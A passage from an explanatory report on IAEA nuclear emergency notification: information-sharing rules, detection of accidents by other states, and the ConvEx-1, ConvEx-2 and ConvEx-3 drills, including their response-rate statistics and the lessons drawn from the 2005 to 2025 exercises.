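Other states can use the request form to ask for more information. Under article 6 of the convention, when an affected state asks for further information or consultations to limit radiological harm within its borders, the accident state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. The "reasonably practicable" limit is fair, because sixty governments may all ask about the same food exports. An answer posted on USIE reaches all of them at once. The centre can also combine similar questions before passing them to the accident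 state.

Governments further away may care most about what they can tell the public. If the accident state announces an evacuation, reporters in other capitals will ask their own ministers about it within minutes, and the ministers will look foolish or evasive if they first hear of it on television. The accident state should therefore post its public statements on USIE no later than it gives them to the press. The IAEA also needs to word its own statements carefully, because a small difference from the accident state's wording can look like a disagreement about the facts.

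The accident state also has to announce when the emergency is over. This message is easy to neglect, because by then staff are tired and the press has moved on. But other governments may still have staff working in shifts or travel warnings in force, and they need an official date from which to review them. A country may keep some measures after that date, for example if contaminated food could still arrive, but it should make a new decision to keep them rather than let them continue by default.

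### Who may see the information

The sender can restrict the information to the IAEA's Secretariat, share it with the competent authorities of other states, or let the public see it. The form also has an encrypted field for sensitive details. A state reporting the theft of a radioactive source might use it to describe how the thieves got past the alarm.

The centre needs the state's consent before it publishes the information. Article 5 of the convention similarly protects information that the notifying state supplies in confidence, but lets receiving states use the rest without restriction.

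These rules make it easier for a government to be candid. Early estimates of a release are often wrong, sometimes by a large factor, and an official who expects an estimate to be made public will hold it back until it is certain. By then it may be too late to help neighbouring states. Confidentiality also lets a state report a suspected attack without revealing to the attacker what the police know. A small state with little experience may find it easier to ask a basic question if only other professionals can see it.

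This harms people outside the system. People living near the border cannot see what their own government knew at 11:00, so they cannot judge whether it should have acted sooner. Journalists and independent scientists have to rely on what officials choose to release. Even after the emergency, outsiders have to trust the IAEA's summaries, because they cannot measure how quickly states reported or how often the centre had to correct a message.

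A more serious problem is that if a sender restricts information to the Secretariat, the IAEA could hold a forecast showing contamination in a neighbouring country and be unable to share it with that country's government. This should not happen with a notification under the treaty, because article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the notification on and to give states the follow-up information if they request it. Voluntary reports have no such safeguard, so IAEA officials could only press the sender to change the restriction or to warn the neighbour itself.

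On balance, the middle level is the right default for the first day of an emergency. Other governments need the uncertain figures to protect people, and the public needs clear advice more than raw reports. The Secretariat-only level is defensible for security details, but not for anything that would help another country decide whether to shelter or evacuate its people. Secrecy also becomes harder to justify with time. If states agreed to publish the messages after, say, two years, with security details removed, they would keep most of the candour and outsiders could check how well the system had worked.

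### When another state notices first

The route described so far depends on the accident state knowing about the accident and being willing to report it. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the rest of Europe could not rely on either. The first alarm in Sweden came at the Forsmark nuclear plant, where staff initially looked for a leak in their own reactor.

The manual recognises that a state which first detects signs of an emergency may also be the notifying state. The treaty duty to notify rests on the state where the accident happened, so the detecting state is usually reporting voluntarily. It can still use the standard report form, and the 2012 edition includes a category that fits its situation, "elevated radiation levels of unknown origin".

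The detecting state's report will differ from the accident state's. The detecting state can say which radioactive substances it measured, where, when and in what quantity. It may also be able to infer the type of accident, because a damaged reactor releases a characteristic mixture, while a melted hospital source usually leaves only one substance. Weather records can suggest where the air came from. But the detecting state cannot report the reactor's condition or how long the release is likely to last, and it should not guess.

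The signs can also turn up in cargo. If a detector at a port finds a strong radioactive source inside a container of scrap metal, the importing country may know that the source is missing before the exporting country's regulator does. Other ports may already have received containers from the same scrapyard, and a quick message would let them check.

Before reporting, the detecting state should rule out its own facilities and a faulty instrument as the source of the reading. These checks take time, and one reading that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence on which to alarm 150 governments. The officer can meanwhile send an early report that describes the reading as unconfirmed and ask neighbouring countries whether they have detected the same thing, since several weak readings along the path of the wind are much stronger evidence than one.

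The centre can then send requests for information to the states where the release might have started. A government that receives one can report the accident, deny it or not reply. The centre cannot overrule a denial, but other governments will have the measurements, and the denial becomes harder to maintain as more monitoring stations report.

Detection is still a poor substitute for a warning from the accident state. A monitoring station can detect a plume only once it has arrived, and by then the detecting state has lost time it could have used to move its people indoors. A quick report may help states further downwind, so the detecting state has good reason to send one even when it cannot say what has happened.

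## Testing whether states answer: the ConvEx-1 drills

The Incident and Emergency Centre tests whether national contact points would answer an alert, even in the middle of the night, by sending them messages and waiting for replies. These ConvEx-1 drills are the lowest level of ConvEx (Convention Exercise), a series whose higher levels simulate emergencies. The IAEA holds roughly ten ConvEx exercises a year across all three levels.

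According to the IAEA, a ConvEx-1 drill tests whether states and international organisations can respond to an alert at any hour within a set time, and confirms their registered contact details. It gives officials no accident to analyse, but it should reveal a wrong number that the centre's yearly request for updates has missed.

Neither convention obliges governments to take part in the exercises. In 2010 the General Conference passed a resolution urging all member states to join them. The 2012 edition of the IAEA's operations manual quotes that resolution and gives the exercises a new scope and schedule.

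### The three drills

ConvEx-1a is a contact check. The centre sends a test message to the national warning points and the competent authorities for emergencies abroad. Warning points should acknowledge it within 30 minutes, at any hour, while the authorities have until the next working day.

If the message arrives at 22:00 on a Friday in a country that works from Monday to Friday, the warning point has until 22:30 to reply and the authority has until Monday. The longer deadline is fair to an office that closes in the evening, but the authority's reply then shows only that the address is right and that somebody reads the mailbox during the week, not that the government could find an expert on Saturday.

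ConvEx-1b tests whether officials inside the country pass the message on. The warning point has to acknowledge the message and alert the authority, which has a target of two hours to respond.

If a police desk acknowledges the Friday message at 22:10 but leaves it for the day shift, the state still passes ConvEx-1a as long as the authority replies on Monday, but it fails ConvEx-1b because nobody has phoned the on-call expert by midnight. A government whose warning point is in a police or civil-protection control room should care more about its ConvEx-1b result than about the simple contact check in ConvEx-1a.

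A drill with two steps is also harder to complete. Suppose 90 per cent of warning points acknowledge the message, and 80 per cent of those also get a timely response from their authority. Then only 72 per cent of states complete the drill. Someone who saw only the 90 per cent figure would not know that more than a quarter of states had no specialist looking at the alert after two hours.

In ConvEx-1c, a state tests the centre by sending a message to Vienna and seeing whether staff respond. In normal mode, the result depends on the guard and the on-call officer. The obvious standard for the response time is the 15 minutes that the manual suggests for acknowledging a real notification.

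The centre's staff also practise in four full response exercises that the IAEA runs each year within its Secretariat. Colleagues organise those, whereas a ConvEx-1c message comes from outside. The drill also gives the state's officers a reason to send a message, which they may otherwise never do, and lets them find and fix problems such as an expired USIE password.

### The secret hour and the announced fortnight

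The centre announces a 14-day window for a drill but does not reveal the hour. The IAEA also shares its exercise schedules with member states in advance to encourage broad participation.

Announcing the test window makes officials less likely to mistake it for a real accident, and lets a government dealing with a flood or an election warn the centre that a late reply does not mean its line has failed. The announcement also improves the network a little, because a conscientious administrator will check the telephone numbers when it arrives.

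Announcing a drill in advance inflates the results. A contact point that knows a test is coming can put its best officer on the rota, clear the spam folder and remind the night shift what to do, but a real accident comes without notice. The drill therefore measures how well a state answers when it expects a message, which is probably close to the best it can do.

The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. Suppose a state has two drills a year, each in a separate fortnight, and is on alert for those 28 days. If it answers 95 per cent of messages on those days and 60 per cent on the others, its drill record would show 95 per cent, but its rate over the whole year would be about 63 per cent.

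For the same reason, a failure is more informative than a pass. A state that misses a message during a fortnight when it knew one was coming is unlikely to do better without warning on a Sunday in August.

The hour of a drill also affects what it tests. An office open for eight hours on each of ten working days is staffed for 80 of the 336 hours in a fortnight, or 24 per cent. If the centre picked the hour at random, that office would be closed for about three drills in four. If the centre usually chose Vienna working hours, a European ministry could pass repeatedly with no night cover. A message sent at 10:00 in Vienna in July reaches New York at 04:00 and Wellington at 20:00, so the same drill is a different test in each region, and results are hard to compare between regions without the drill times.

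The IAEA could measure how announcing a drill affects the response rate. Each year, it could send an unannounced test to 20 or 30 randomly chosen warning points, with their governments' agreement in principle, and compare the response rate with that of the announced drills. Similar rates would justify more trust in the ordinary drills, while a far lower unannounced rate would show the centre how much its usual figures overstate how often warning points respond without notice.

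### What the IAEA has published

Very few response rates are public. As mentioned above, 51 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2023 and 42 per cent in 2024. These are the clearest figures available, but the IAEA does not break them down by region or role, or say whether the "communication tests" they come from were ConvEx-1 drills. It also does not say how quickly the contact points replied, so the share that answered within 30 minutes could be lower than 42 per cent.

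In the same review, the IAEA describes participation in ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 in 2024 as high for most exercises. This probably doesn't contradict the response rate, because participation usually refers to states rather than contact points. If one of a state's four contact points replies, the state may count as a participant but add only one reply out of four to the response rate.

In its *Prepared to Respond* brochure, from about 2020, the IAEA counted over 270 contact points in member states. If a test in 2024 went to 270 contact points in the 150 or so states registered on USIE, a 42 per cent confirmation rate means that about 113 of them confirmed it. Even if each was in a different state, about 37 states sent no confirmation. The number is higher if some states confirmed twice. This bound is rough because the network has changed since the brochure and the published rate may combine several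 tests.

On the same assumption, the fall from 51 to 42 per cent amounts to about 24 contact points. Two years of results are too few to call this a decline. If each contact point had replied or failed to reply independently, chance could easily have produced a fall of up to about eight percentage points, and the actual fall of nine is only just outside that range. But contact points do not fail independently, since a public holiday in a dozen countries or a fault in the centre's email could stop 24 of them from replying at once.

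A lack of staff may explain the silence. In their 2024 entries in the IAEA's self-assessment system, states reported that the two requirements they had implemented least were staffing response organisations and managing radioactive waste in an emergency. They had done best on infrastructure, according to the IAEA. This would fit a network in which the telephones work but nobody is there to answer them. The evidence is indirect, because staffing for a nuclear emergency covers far more than keeping someone on duty overnight to answer alerts, and it relies on governments' assessments of themselves.

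### How to read a response rate

A response rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 states answer a drill.

| The 120 answers as a share of | Illustrative number of states | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All member states | 180 | 67% |
| States with a registered contact point | 150 | 80% |
| States that the centre invited to the drill | 130 | 92% |

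All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. A government that wants to know how much of the world an alert would reach needs the 67 per cent rate, which includes states with no contact point. The centre's staff may care more about the 80 per cent, because they can train existing contact points. The 92 per cent would mostly be useful for judging the drill itself, and it would rise if the centre stopped inviting states that never reply.

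The numerator has to be defined just as carefully. It could include only answers that arrive within 30 minutes, or all answers, however late. An automatic "out of office" email should not count. If a state lists both a police desk and a health ministry, somebody has to decide whether one reply is enough.

Even a well-defined response rate is uncertain. If the 150 states were a random sample from a much larger group and 120 answered, the rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 73 to 86 per cent. True rates within that range fit the result reasonably well, so a rise to 83 per cent in the next drill would not be enough to show an improvement.

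But the 150 states are not a random sample. If the centre tested every state with a contact point, then 80 per cent is the exact rate for that hour on that day, and the uncertainty is about other hours. The simple formula probably gives too narrow a range for those, because the states all faced the same conditions. One drill on a Tuesday morning is in some ways a single observation, however many states reply. The centre would learn more from four drills at different times of the day and week than from one drill with four times as many contact points.

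### What one state's record can show

A neighbour of a nuclear country cares less about the world average than about whether that one country answers, but a single country's record contains few drills. Ten drills in five years would be a respectable record, and passing all ten would look excellent.

If a state answers ten drills in a row, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it answers at least about 74 per cent of the time. This assumes that the drills are independent and that the state has the same probability *p* of answering each one, so its chance of answering all ten is *p* to the power of ten. For *p* = 0.74 that chance is about 5 per cent, and for any lower *p* it is smaller. The state's true rate may well be 99 per cent, but ten drills are too few to establish that.

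One missed message out of ten greatly reduces the lower limit, to about 61 per cent by the same method.

To show a pass rate of at least 90 per cent, a state would need to pass 29 drills in a row. At two drills a year that would take more than 14 years, by which time the officers, the telephone system and probably the ministry would have changed. To show a rate of at least 95 per cent, it would need to pass 59 in a row, which would take nearly 30 years.

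The centre can show that it answers reliably sooner than any one state can, because every state can test it. If 30 states each ran one ConvEx-1c drill in a year and the centre answered all of them, it could claim a response rate of at least 90 per cent.

A single state's drill results are probably not independent. Its ten passes may all be due to one careful administrator who reads every announcement and briefs the night shift herself. Once she retires, those passes are little guide to how her successor will perform. A state should therefore give more weight to its latest drills and test again soon after moving an office or replacing an administrator.

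More frequent drills would help, and a contact check takes a warning point only a few minutes. A monthly test would give a state 29 results in under two and a half years. But night staff who receive a harmless message from Vienna every month may start to acknowledge them without reading. A sensible compromise would be to run a short automated check of the channels every month and test the people with ConvEx-1b drills at irregular intervals.

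An individual government can learn more from the details of a failure than from the overall failure rate. If its warning point replied to the email but not the fax, the fax machine needs to be repaired or removed. If the warning point acknowledged the message in five minutes but the authority took nine hours to respond, the written instructions need to be reviewed. If staff did not know what the message was, they could take the IAEA's five-day course on notification and reporting, which is designed for people who work at contact points.

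### Who may see the results

The IAEA keeps the full results behind the USIE login and gives a state the details of its own performance on request. A state should request these details after every drill, even if it believes it passed, because it may have missed a message sent to a channel it had forgotten about.

There are reasonable arguments for this secrecy. Governments join the drills voluntarily, and one that expected to be named publicly for failing might stop taking part. The centre could then no longer use the drills to find out whether that government's contact number was wrong. Hostile groups could also use a public list to learn which countries are slow to answer a warning at night.

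The cost is that people outside the system cannot judge it. From the published figures, they cannot work out:

- whether the same states fail every year or different ones do;
- whether the silent contact points are in countries with reactors, or next to them;
- whether warning points do better than the authorities for emergencies abroad;
- how much worse the results are at night and at weekends; or
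- whether a state that failed has since put things right.

Because of these gaps in what the IAEA has published, the 42 per cent figure does not show how well the network works. Nearly all the missing replies could have come from specialist offices in states whose warning points answered promptly, in which case the network would work much better than the figure suggests. But if they came from warning points, hundreds of millions of people could be living under governments that would learn of an accident from the news.

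Most of the secrecy isn't needed for its purpose. The IAEA could publish the rates for each drill by region, role and time of day without naming states, along with the number of states that had missed three drills in a row. Where a region has few states, it could combine groups so that nobody could identify the one that failed. Any government could also publish its own results now, and would have good reason to if it wanted its neighbours' confidence.

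### What a prompt reply does not prove

An officer can acknowledge a test within two minutes without knowing which plant the message concerns. With little extra effort, the centre could check that the officer has at least read the message by asking for details from it, such as the name of the imaginary plant and the hour of the imaginary release. The higher-level exercises test whether a government can turn a report into sound advice for its public.

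Conversely, a contact point that does not confirm a test may still respond to a real alert, because the duty officer would see the reactor accident on television and look for the message. A missed drill is a reason to call that state and find out what happened.

The ConvEx-1 drills are least informative about whether a state would report its own accident. ConvEx-1a and ConvEx-1b test whether a government can receive a warning about an emergency elsewhere, which it has every reason to want. Reporting an accident at home is harder because it may embarrass ministers and damage exports. ConvEx-1c requires a state to send a message, but a test message contains no bad news and needs no minister's approval. If the drills had existed in April 1986, a Soviet duty officer could have acknowledged one within minutes on the 25th and still had no permission to tell anyone about the Chernobyl accident on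 the 26th.

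## Testing whether states report and respond correctly: the ConvEx-2 and ConvEx-3 exercises

A contact point may acknowledge an alert within minutes but then choose the wrong form, misread the reply or send its report too late to help. The IAEA tests for these mistakes in ConvEx-2 and ConvEx-3, the two higher levels of the exercise series. A ConvEx-2 exercise tests one part of the system, such as requests for help. A ConvEx-3 exercise simulates a severe emergency from the first alarm, runs for a day or more and involves dozens of governments.

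### The seven ConvEx-2 exercises

The IAEA's operations manual divides ConvEx-2 into seven types.

| Exercise | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 2a | Whether competent authorities can complete the right reporting forms |
| 2b | Requesting and offering international assistance |
| 2c | The response to a transnational emergency |
| 2d | The response to an emergency that starts with a security event, such as sabotage |
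| 2e | Assessment and prognosis (what has happened at the site, and what is likely to happen next) |
| 2f | The joint work of international organisations |
| 2g | Communication with the public |

The text and the table in the 2019 manual give different frequencies for some of these exercises, so a government should plan from the schedule the IAEA shares in advance.

ConvEx-2a is the next step for a state that has passed its contact checks. The competent authority works from the facts of an invented emergency, chooses a form, fills it in and submits it. ConvEx-1c only requires a state to get a message through to Vienna, whereas ConvEx-2a also tests what the message contains. The centre can compare the form with the facts and tell the authority what is missing. If many authorities get the same field wrong, the problem is probably with the form.

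In a larger exercise, a ConvEx-3 in Morocco, documents sent in other formats often reached other states late or not in their original form. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) lists what Morocco sent and when other states could read it. Morocco submitted four standard report forms through USIE, and the centre published each within 15 to 39 minutes. Morocco also emailed dozens of documents. The centre published 13 of these unchanged, but seven of the 13 took more than two hours to appear. Those seven included a terrorist group's threat of further attacks, which arrived at 16:16 and appeared at 18:29. Another 25 items never appeared in their original form, although the centre's staff could use them in summaries.

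The emailed documents were more varied than the forms, and several arrived in the middle of the night, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The Moroccan team also had to translate each message, review it and get it approved, and at times the work overwhelmed it. Its evaluators recommended dedicated staff for USIE. A few ConvEx-2a drills beforehand might have led them to the same conclusion with much less effort.

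ConvEx-2b takes longer, because governments need time to decide what help they can send. *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (Tarsitano, 2020) describes one that ran for three days, 24 to 26 March 2020, with 35 countries and two of the World Meteorological Organization's regional centres. The IAEA went ahead with it in the first weeks of Europe's COVID-19 lockdowns. This probably made it a better test than the planners had intended, since a reactor accident could also happen when many staff are at home.

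### How a national exercise becomes an international one

A ConvEx-3 is built around an exercise that one country is holding anyway. According to the 2013 report, the IAEA invites member states to host at least 18 months ahead and expects offers in the six months that follow. The host has to:

- be a member state that uses the current edition of the operations manual;
- simulate a significant release that requires protective actions and affects other countries;
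- involve its national warning point, its competent authorities and the facility where the accident happens;
- keep the exercise going for at least 24 hours after its first message to the IAEA;
- guarantee that it intends to stay in contact with the centre throughout; and
- assign at least one person to work on the exercise for 12 months.

Priority goes to regions that have not yet hosted a ConvEx-3 exercise, but in practice the IAEA may have few offers to choose from. In July 2010 it invited states to host an exercise in 2012, and the following February it wrote to South Korea and China to encourage them to offer. After the Fukushima accident it postponed the exercise to 2013. Morocco, which has no nuclear power plants, offered in July 2011. That November the centre asked states with nuclear power programmes to reconsider, but none offered, so Morocco hosted. Romania hosted the 2005 exercise,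 though Slovenia had also offered, a month before Romania did.

Detailed preparation begins at least a year before the exercise. International organisations coordinate their plans through the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, and a working group of that committee builds the international part of the exercise around the host's scenario. For the 2005 exercise, the group included officials from six of Romania's neighbours.

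The scenario has to be severe enough that other countries would need to respond. The 2005 exercise simulated an accident in which a fitting failed in the reactor at Cernavodă, the containment did not close and several cooling valves did not open. The plant estimated the probability of this sequence at less than two in ten billion per year, according to the IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005). The planners accepted such an unlikely scenario because a more likely accident would not have released enough radiation to test plans outside the site.

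Morocco's scenario instead involved distant countries through ships and air passengers. Terrorists set off a bomb containing caesium-137 in the port of Tangier Med, killing 38 people. Later the same day, they set off a second radioactive bomb in Marrakech. Six ships left the port without permission, bound for Chile, Egypt, Greece, Iceland, Portugal and Tunisia. Tourists who had been in Marrakech were waiting for flights to Barcelona, Lisbon, Frankfurt, Paris and Istanbul. Officials in Iceland, 3,000 kilometres away, could therefore have to decide whether to let a possibly contaminated ship dock.

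Three groups take part on the day of the exercise. The players respond as they would in an emergency. The controllers know the script and feed in "injects", which are simulated events or messages that the players must handle. The evaluators watch and grade. Each inject has a planned time, a recipient and an action that the controller expects in response. For example, one inject had another government ask the IAEA what had happened. It was planned for 40 minutes after the first explosion, 20 minutes before Morocco was due to send its first notice. The centre then had to ask Morocco.

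Injects also keep the exercise moving when somebody fails to act. The Moroccan timetable allowed for a message from France or, if none came, an inject in its place. This is reasonable when thousands of people have set aside two days, but it means a missed message does not cause the trouble it would in a real emergency. In 2005 the controllers at the IAEA had to direct some of the players' actions to keep the exercise going as planned.

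Each state chooses how much to do. At level A, its contact points receive and confirm messages. This covers what a ConvEx-1 drill tests and adds practice in using the website. At level B, the state also tests parts of its own emergency response. Of the 58 states that joined Morocco in the 2013 exercise, 24 chose level B. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how many governments practised making a decision.

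Afterwards, evaluators grade each objective. "Excellent" means that the players met it without problems, "satisfactory" that they met it with some weaknesses, and "unsatisfactory" that they did not meet it. Evaluators also rate each weakness as minor, major or critical and trace it to planning, training or resources. A satisfactory grade can be given despite a serious weakness. In 2005, Slovenia gave itself four satisfactory grades and one excellent, even though it reported its lack of procedures for a nuclear accident abroad as a critical weakness.

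### The exercises since 2001

| Host and site | Date | Length and participation |
|---|---|---|
| France, Gravelines | 22–23 May 2001 | Held over two days |
| Romania, Cernavodă | 11–12 May 2005 | 38 hours; 62 states and 8 organisations |
| Mexico, Laguna Verde | 9–10 July 2008 | 43 hours; 75 states and 10 organisations |
| Morocco, Tangier Med and Marrakech | 20–21 November 2013 | 25 hours; 58 states and 9 organisations, besides Morocco and the IAEA |
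| Hungary, Paks | 21–22 June 2017 | 36 hours; 82 states and 10 or 11 organisations |
| United Arab Emirates | 2021 | About 75 states |
| Romania, Cernavodă | 24–25 June 2025 | 36 hours; over 75 states and 10 organisations |

The 2013 report counts the French exercise as the first in the series, but the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, the registration notice for 2025, calls Romania's 2005 exercise the first ConvEx-3. The two sources seem to differ only over the name, because the 2005 report describes the Romanian exercise as the second of its kind.

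The figures for 2017 also vary. The IAEA's *Large-scale International Exercise Evaluating Response to a Nuclear Emergency Concludes* (2017) lists 82 member states and, on the same page, both 10 and 11 organisations. The IAEA's plan for the exercise listed 83 states. Both state figures are higher than the roughly 75 in 2021. Participation in 2025 was probably about the same as in 2008, so the series has not grown much in 17 years, and more than half of the IAEA's member states still do not take part.

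Most of the detailed findings come from the full reports the IAEA published on the 2005 and 2013 exercises. The shorter accounts of the 2008 and 2017 exercises are mainly useful for information about countries far from the accident.

The 2008 ConvEx-3 exercise simulated a fire in a pump room at the Laguna Verde nuclear power plant, on Mexico's east coast. *43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008) describes an emergency with actual effects for a few states, potential effects for some and "perceived" effects for many. Switzerland was in the last group. According to *Übung ConvEx III*, an account by the Swiss National Emergency Operations Centre (NAZ), Switzerland would not have been affected, and the centre's main task was to inform the public, above all Swiss people in Mexico and their relatives at home. It worked with the foreign ministry's travel advice section, which would have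 set up a hotline.

Distance also affects how useful an exercise is to a country. Slovenia found the Moroccan exercise less useful than a large reactor accident would have been, because the threat to Slovenia was limited. Australia is even further from Hungary, where the 2017 exercise was set, but ARPANSA's *2016–17 Annual Report* states that the Australian radiation regulator took part to test its own arrangements for a severe accident abroad. Even a distant government that never has to tell people to stay indoors can use the two days to practise travel advice and food controls.

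### What went wrong in 2005 and 2013

The first reports in the 2005 exercise were slow. The simulated release began at 03:03 UTC and stopped at 04:00. Romania submitted its first report on ENAC, the website then in use, at 04:49, but other states could not read it there until 06:31. News that the release had stopped did not appear until 08:15, more than four hours later.

The IAEA wrote that the website had cut typical publishing times from over an hour in the previous exercise to between 5 and 15 minutes. Its table of messages supports this only for the later part of the exercise. Seven of the first eight messages took more than an hour to appear, and 11 of all 27 appeared within 15 minutes. The centre was slowest in the opening hours, when other governments most needed to know what was happening, and did not reach its best times until most of the decisions had been made.

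Hungary's duty officer received the IAEA's first notification at 7:30, presumably local time, which would be an hour before the report appeared on the ENAC website. Moldova received a direct warning from Romania 27 minutes before the IAEA's, and Ukraine learned of the accident from Bulgaria 70 minutes before it heard from the IAEA. These results support the manual's advice that an accident state should warn its neighbours directly.

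Romania's first report reached the IAEA 1 hour and 49 minutes after the accident began, which would meet the two-hour limit that the manual now suggests. But Austria's evaluators thought that even a two-hour delay before the first international notice would be too long for urgent protective measures.

Morocco and the centre did better in 2013. Morocco submitted its first report 80 minutes after the explosion, and the centre published it 26 minutes later. Other states could read it on the protected website 1 hour and 46 minutes after the explosion, about half the time it had taken in 2005. The improvement is large, but the scenarios differed too much for a precise comparison, and the centre had far fewer forms to handle in 2013.

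Messages also got stuck inside the organisations that received them. In the 2005 exercise, a joint environmental unit of two United Nations bodies received ten faxes about the accident. Its registry passed them only to the leader of its emergency response system, who was absent, and the unit never activated its response. Its failure to receive the test fax before the exercise had been a warning. In Hungary, the duty officer spent his time forwarding messages because Romania, the IAEA and the European Union each sent the same ones to the number meant for first alerts.

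Some failures involved language, planning, staffing or legal authority rather than equipment. Moldova's decisions were delayed because few of its responders had good English and it needed translators. Serbia and Montenegro took part without an emergency plan or an adequate regulator, and concluded that much had to be done to reach even a minimal level of preparedness. In 2013, Europol, the EU's police agency, could spare only one specialist in radiological and similar threats, so it could not cover three shifts. It also lacked a legal agreement allowing it to share non-public information with the IAEA or Morocco, which more drills would not fix.

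The organisers caused some of the trouble. For the 2013 exercise, the planners had agreed to use old weather data for Tangier, but in the days beforehand Moroccan officials asked the French forecasting centre for a change. The published plume then moved north-west instead of north-east and started from Ceuta instead of Tangier Med. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which had been preparing with the others for over a year, complained that nobody had consulted the players' controllers. It had to use maps that did not match its instructions to work out which airspace was at risk.

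The most worrying failure for border regions is that neighbouring countries decided separately how to protect their people. In the 2013 exercise, with a few exceptions, participating countries did not consult each other on protective measures. The IAEA found little or no improvement since the 2005 and 2008 exercises. If one government evacuates a town while another tells a village two kilometres away to carry on as normal, people in both places will have reason to doubt their instructions.

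### Cernavodă, June 2025

Romania, which has five neighbours, hosted the exercise again in 2025, at Cernavodă, the same plant as twenty years earlier. Cernavodă is the country's only nuclear power plant and lies about 160 kilometres east of Bucharest, near the Black Sea. Its operator, Nuclearelectrica, and the Romanian regulator developed the scenario, a severe accident with a significant release of radioactive material.

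The exercise began on 24 June and ended at about 17:45 Central European time on 25 June, after 36 hours. According to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025), over 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part. The NEA's total of 85 counts "national and international organisations", not countries. About 75 countries plus 10 international organisations also makes 85, so the two accounts probably agree. Reading the NEA's figure as 85 countries would wrongly suggest that 2025 beat the record set in Hungary.

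Participants practised most of what a government would have to do in the first two days of a reactor accident. They simulated evacuations and the distribution of iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland. They also restricted food and trade on the basis of radiation assessments, organised medical care and told the public what to do. The centre exchanged information through USIE and its radiation monitoring system. Some participants were in Romania and others took part from home, as IAEA (2025) explained the day before.

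The exercise went further than earlier ones in four ways. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures; the 2013 report had found such coordination to be an unresolved weakness. The scenario included attacks on the plant's physical protection and computer systems. An expanded social media simulator tested how organisations communicate with the public during a crisis. Teams from seven countries carried out a field exercise.

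In the field exercise, expert teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States measured radiation together from the air and on the ground. They worked through RANET, the IAEA's assistance network. Teams from several countries have to get themselves and their instruments to the right place, and agree on who covers which area, which units to report in and how to combine their results into one map. Exchanging messages can't test whether they can do this. In most exercises, a government can offer an aircraft by filling in a form, without having to show that it would arrive.

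Other participants had narrower jobs. The NEA practised surveying the decisions and recommendations of governments outside the accident state, which should make it easier to spot neighbouring countries giving different advice. China CDC's *"ConvEx-3 (2025)" International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded* reports that the Chinese centre for medical help in nuclear accidents took part through the World Health Organization's radiation network.

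The IAEA's announcement on the closing day describes the exercise as a success and lists what was new. It mentions no failures, but the evaluators had not yet reported. The IAEA said it would collect feedback in the following weeks. The final report was meant to guide preparations for a conference in Riyadh that December, and a technical meeting was to discuss the lessons.

Such a report would be most useful if it included a table of message times like the one for 2005, because a list of participants cannot show whether the system has improved. The times could be compared because the host and plant were the same and several of the same neighbours took part. If Romania's first report reached other states within half an hour in 2025, compared with three and a half hours on the website in 2005, that would be good evidence of improvement.

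### Did the lessons change anything?

Duplicate reporting is the clearest case of a lesson that led to a change. In 2005, EU members had to follow the same accident on two systems, the IAEA's ENAC and the EU's alert system, ECURIE. Austria complained that officials had to read every message twice to see whether it was new, and Italy objected to entering the same information in both systems. The evaluators called for a common platform. By 2013 the two systems used a common set of data, and the European Commission found it much easier to work with both, although it still wanted them to exchange messages automatically.

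The exercise was probably not the only reason for this change, since member states were also pressing for a single reporting channel. But the complaints from 2005 were specific, the change addressed them, and a later exercise confirmed that it helped, a combination that few of the other recommendations have.

Scenarios have changed too. Martincic and Obrentz wrote in 2008 that the next step was to practise for emergencies with a security component. Morocco's exercise was the first ConvEx-3 to include one. Its report recommended including security more often, and the 2025 exercise also had a security component. The centre also changed how it hands over between shifts. The European Commission noted in 2005 that shifts needed time to overlap, and in 2013 the IAEA tried replacing only part of a team at once, which helped staff pass on what they knew.

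Other lessons recurred from one exercise to the next. In 2005 Portugal asked that participants follow the same procedure in an exercise as in a real emergency. Eight years later the IAEA was still recommending that exercises use the real emergency channels, because otherwise nobody tests them. The 2005 report also found little coordination of press releases, and a footnote said that earlier exercises had identified a similar lesson but that it was "obviously not learned". By 2013 the IAEA reported that press coordination had improved significantly since 2008.

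Two planned changes to the exercise series seem not to have happened. Martincic and Obrentz expected exercises to become more frequent than every three to five years, but the gaps since have been five, four, four and four years. The 2013 report recommended that the IAEA look into exercises lasting several days, but the ones in 2017 and 2025 lasted 36 hours, less than Mexico's in 2008. The likely reason for both is that longer or more frequent exercises would need even more staff from governments that already send too few.

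Longer exercises would be most useful for testing assistance. Under the Moroccan timetable, the host asked for help searching for radioactive sources after seven and a half hours and accepted an assistance plan after 24 hours and 45 minutes, just before the exercise ended. NATO's disaster response centre pointed out that real governments take much longer to offer and accept help. Three evaluators graded international assistance unsatisfactory, more than for any other common objective.

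### How much a good result proves

The organisers mostly present these exercises as a way to find faults. Rafael Martincic, who led the preparation and evaluation of the Mexican exercise, called it a success because it had shown weak points as well as strengths, according to Scoop's *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency* (2008). In 2017 the IAEA said its aims were to improve cooperation, exchange information promptly, test the arrangements for assistance and practise informing the public. By these standards the exercises work well. The absent official and the missing procedures for accidents abroad were real faults, and it is much better to find them in an exercise than in a real emergency.

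The same exercises are weak evidence that the system would work in a real accident, though governments may be tempted to cite them as proof. One reason is that everyone has time to prepare. For 2025 the IAEA announced the dates and the name of the plant months ahead, and states had to register by 8 March. To prepare for the 2005 exercise, Romania trained all its staff to activate the emergency system, and it then graded activation as excellent. In 2013 the organisers kept the starting hour secret, which helped, but they also held a communication test the day before. Turkey took a better approach in that exercise by not telling its own foreign ministry or its embassy in Morocco beforehand.

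The states that take part may also be better prepared than those that don't. Serbia and Montenegro was an exception, but a government with no plan and few staff has an obvious reason to decline. The roughly 100 member states that were not in the 2025 exercise could well include most of those that would struggle.

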